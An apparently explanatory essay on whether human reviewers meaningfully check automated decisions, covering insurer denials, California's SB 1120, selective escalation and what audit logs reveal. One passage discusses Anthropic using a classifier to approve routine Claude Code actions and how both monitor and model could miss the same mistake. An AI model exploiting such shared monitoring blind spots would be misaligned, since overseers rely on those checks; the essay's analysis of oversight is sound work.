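Easier appeals can also raise the chance that a missed error is discovered. The EDPS recommends clear appeal routes, feedback forms and anonymous reporting, but gives no figures on their effect. The effect could be large, because in the earlier model a moderate rise in the chance of discovery was enough to make a reviewer who read nothing start reading.

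That result depends on the reviewer who signed the decision finding out that it was overturned. If a separate appeals department corrects the decision and pays the claimant without telling the reviewer, the reviewer learns nothing. More appeals also mean more cases to review, so an office that moves first reviewers to appeals could easily make the original decisions worse.

### California requires a doctor's decision

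California's legislature responded to insurers' use of software with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. According to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), only a licensed physician or other health professional may determine whether care is medically necessary. The rules cover AI, algorithms and any "other software tool", so an insurer wouldn't avoid them by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its system is not an algorithm.

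Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that the law appears to cover reviews before, during and after treatment. The coverage of reviews after treatment matters because PxDx handled bills for tests that patients had already had. The law also has disclosure and audit requirements, which could give a regulator access to evidence that the plaintiffs in the Cigna case have had to seek through a lawsuit.

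However, the requirement for a professional is older than the law. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) summarizes existing law as already requiring review by a licensed physician or another professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues. Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors, and they signed the denials. The rule about who decides therefore did not prevent the practice alleged in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, although it later gave the judge a reason to let part of the case continue.

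SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and doesn't regulate how insurers pay or evaluate their doctors. California's time limits on insurers' reviews are deadlines for reaching a decision, which protect patients from delay but, if anything, push doctors to go faster. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, comes closer to describing the review itself. It requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds and to use independent medical judgment. This would make signing a batch of unopened files very hard to defend, but it would not obviously rule out the four-minute average that Debby Day described for prior authorisation.

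A fixed minimum review time may not help much, judging by laboratory experiments with forced delays. Forbidding targets and bonuses for speed might work better because it would remove a reason to hurry, but doctors could still be rushed if an insurer hired too few of them. To test such laws, a regulator could compare how long doctors spent on denials, and how many denials an outside reviewer overturned, before and after the laws took effect.

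### Asking people fewer questions

Some institutions can't afford more reviewers, or have more decisions than any realistic number of reviewers could handle. They can instead send reviewers fewer questions and try to choose ones that people answer well.

The mildest attempt to restore real review is to group many small actions into a plan, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts. A plan takes longer to read than a command, but it can replace dozens of prompts, so the total review time may well fall.

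An institution can also escalate only selected cases to a person. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes for 480 cases. Based on the earlier detection curve, reviewing each case for one minute would catch 18% of the errors. If software instead selected 48 cases for ten minutes of review each, the reviewer would catch 86% of the errors in those cases and none in the rest. Selective review would catch more errors overall if the selected cases contained more than about 21% of all errors, which is about twice the 10% expected from a random selection.

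This standard will often be easy to meet, but the EDPS warns that some systems don't detect the cases they are unfit to decide. If a system gives its highest confidence scores to decisions about a group of people it consistently misjudges, it will escalate almost none of them. The 432 unread cases then contain errors that even a careful reviewer won't see. Checking a small random sample of those cases would reveal the problem, but it would take up some of the time saved, and the EDPS points out that sampling generally finds a mistake only after it has done harm.

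The most radical version lets a second automated system approve routine actions, as Anthropic now does by default in Claude Code. The obvious objection is that nobody looks at most actions before they happen, and if both systems are prone to miss the same mistake, nothing stops it. Anthropic's reply is essentially that people were doing little review anyway, since its classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the testers did.

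The reply is persuasive about catching errors, because a person who approves nearly everything adds very little protection and can make everyone else less careful. It is less persuasive when the decision affects someone other than the user. A developer who turns off prompts mostly risks their own work and can turn them back on. A benefit claimant didn't choose the arrangement and may have circumstances that neither system has data about. The finding that reviewers currently do little also doesn't prove that they couldn't do more with time and a file to read.

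An office that replaces rubber-stamp approval with an automated check could use the time saved to hear people who object, which a second classifier can't do.

### Which conditions an auditor could check from logs

In September 2025 the EDPS set out its four conditions for effective oversight and called for standard ways to measure whether they are met. Ordinary system logs can provide much better evidence about some of these conditions than about others.

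| Condition | What logs can show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A way to override | Whether rejections took effect, and how much longer they took than approvals | Whether reviewers knew how to reject |
| Information to judge the proposal | Which files the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the files contained the decisive fact |
| Freedom to disagree | Whether supervisors reversed overrides | Warnings given in person, and overrides that nobody dared to make |
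| The intention to do the job properly | Almost nothing directly | What reviewers wanted, and what their managers rewarded |

The first condition is the easiest to audit, because the auditor can try to reject a case and see what happens. Information is nearly as easy to audit, since access logs alone would show whether Cigna's doctors opened patients' files.

Whether reviewers are free to disagree is hard to check from logs. According to the EDPS, some local managers in the Polish job centres feared scrutiny from above and discouraged or prohibited counsellors from changing a profile. An auditor reading the log would see only that counsellors had agreed with the software, and would have to interview them, preferably without their managers in the room, to find out why.

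Intentions leave even fewer records, so an auditor has to look at what the organisation rewarded. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices. Staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. Those targets were in management documents, which are the same kind of evidence as the records on pay, appraisal and discipline that a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce.

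Reviewers may also favour their organisation even when they have no target to meet. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This bias would not have been visible in a log of quick, well-documented decisions.

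The EDPS recommends adequate review time separately from the four conditions, and time is the simplest thing to record. Planting errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch takes longer but is more informative, because that share would fall if reviewers lacked time, information, freedom or the will to check, though it wouldn't show which was missing. To test whether time was the problem, an office could halve the caseload for some reviewers for a month, change nothing for the others, and plant the same errors for both groups.
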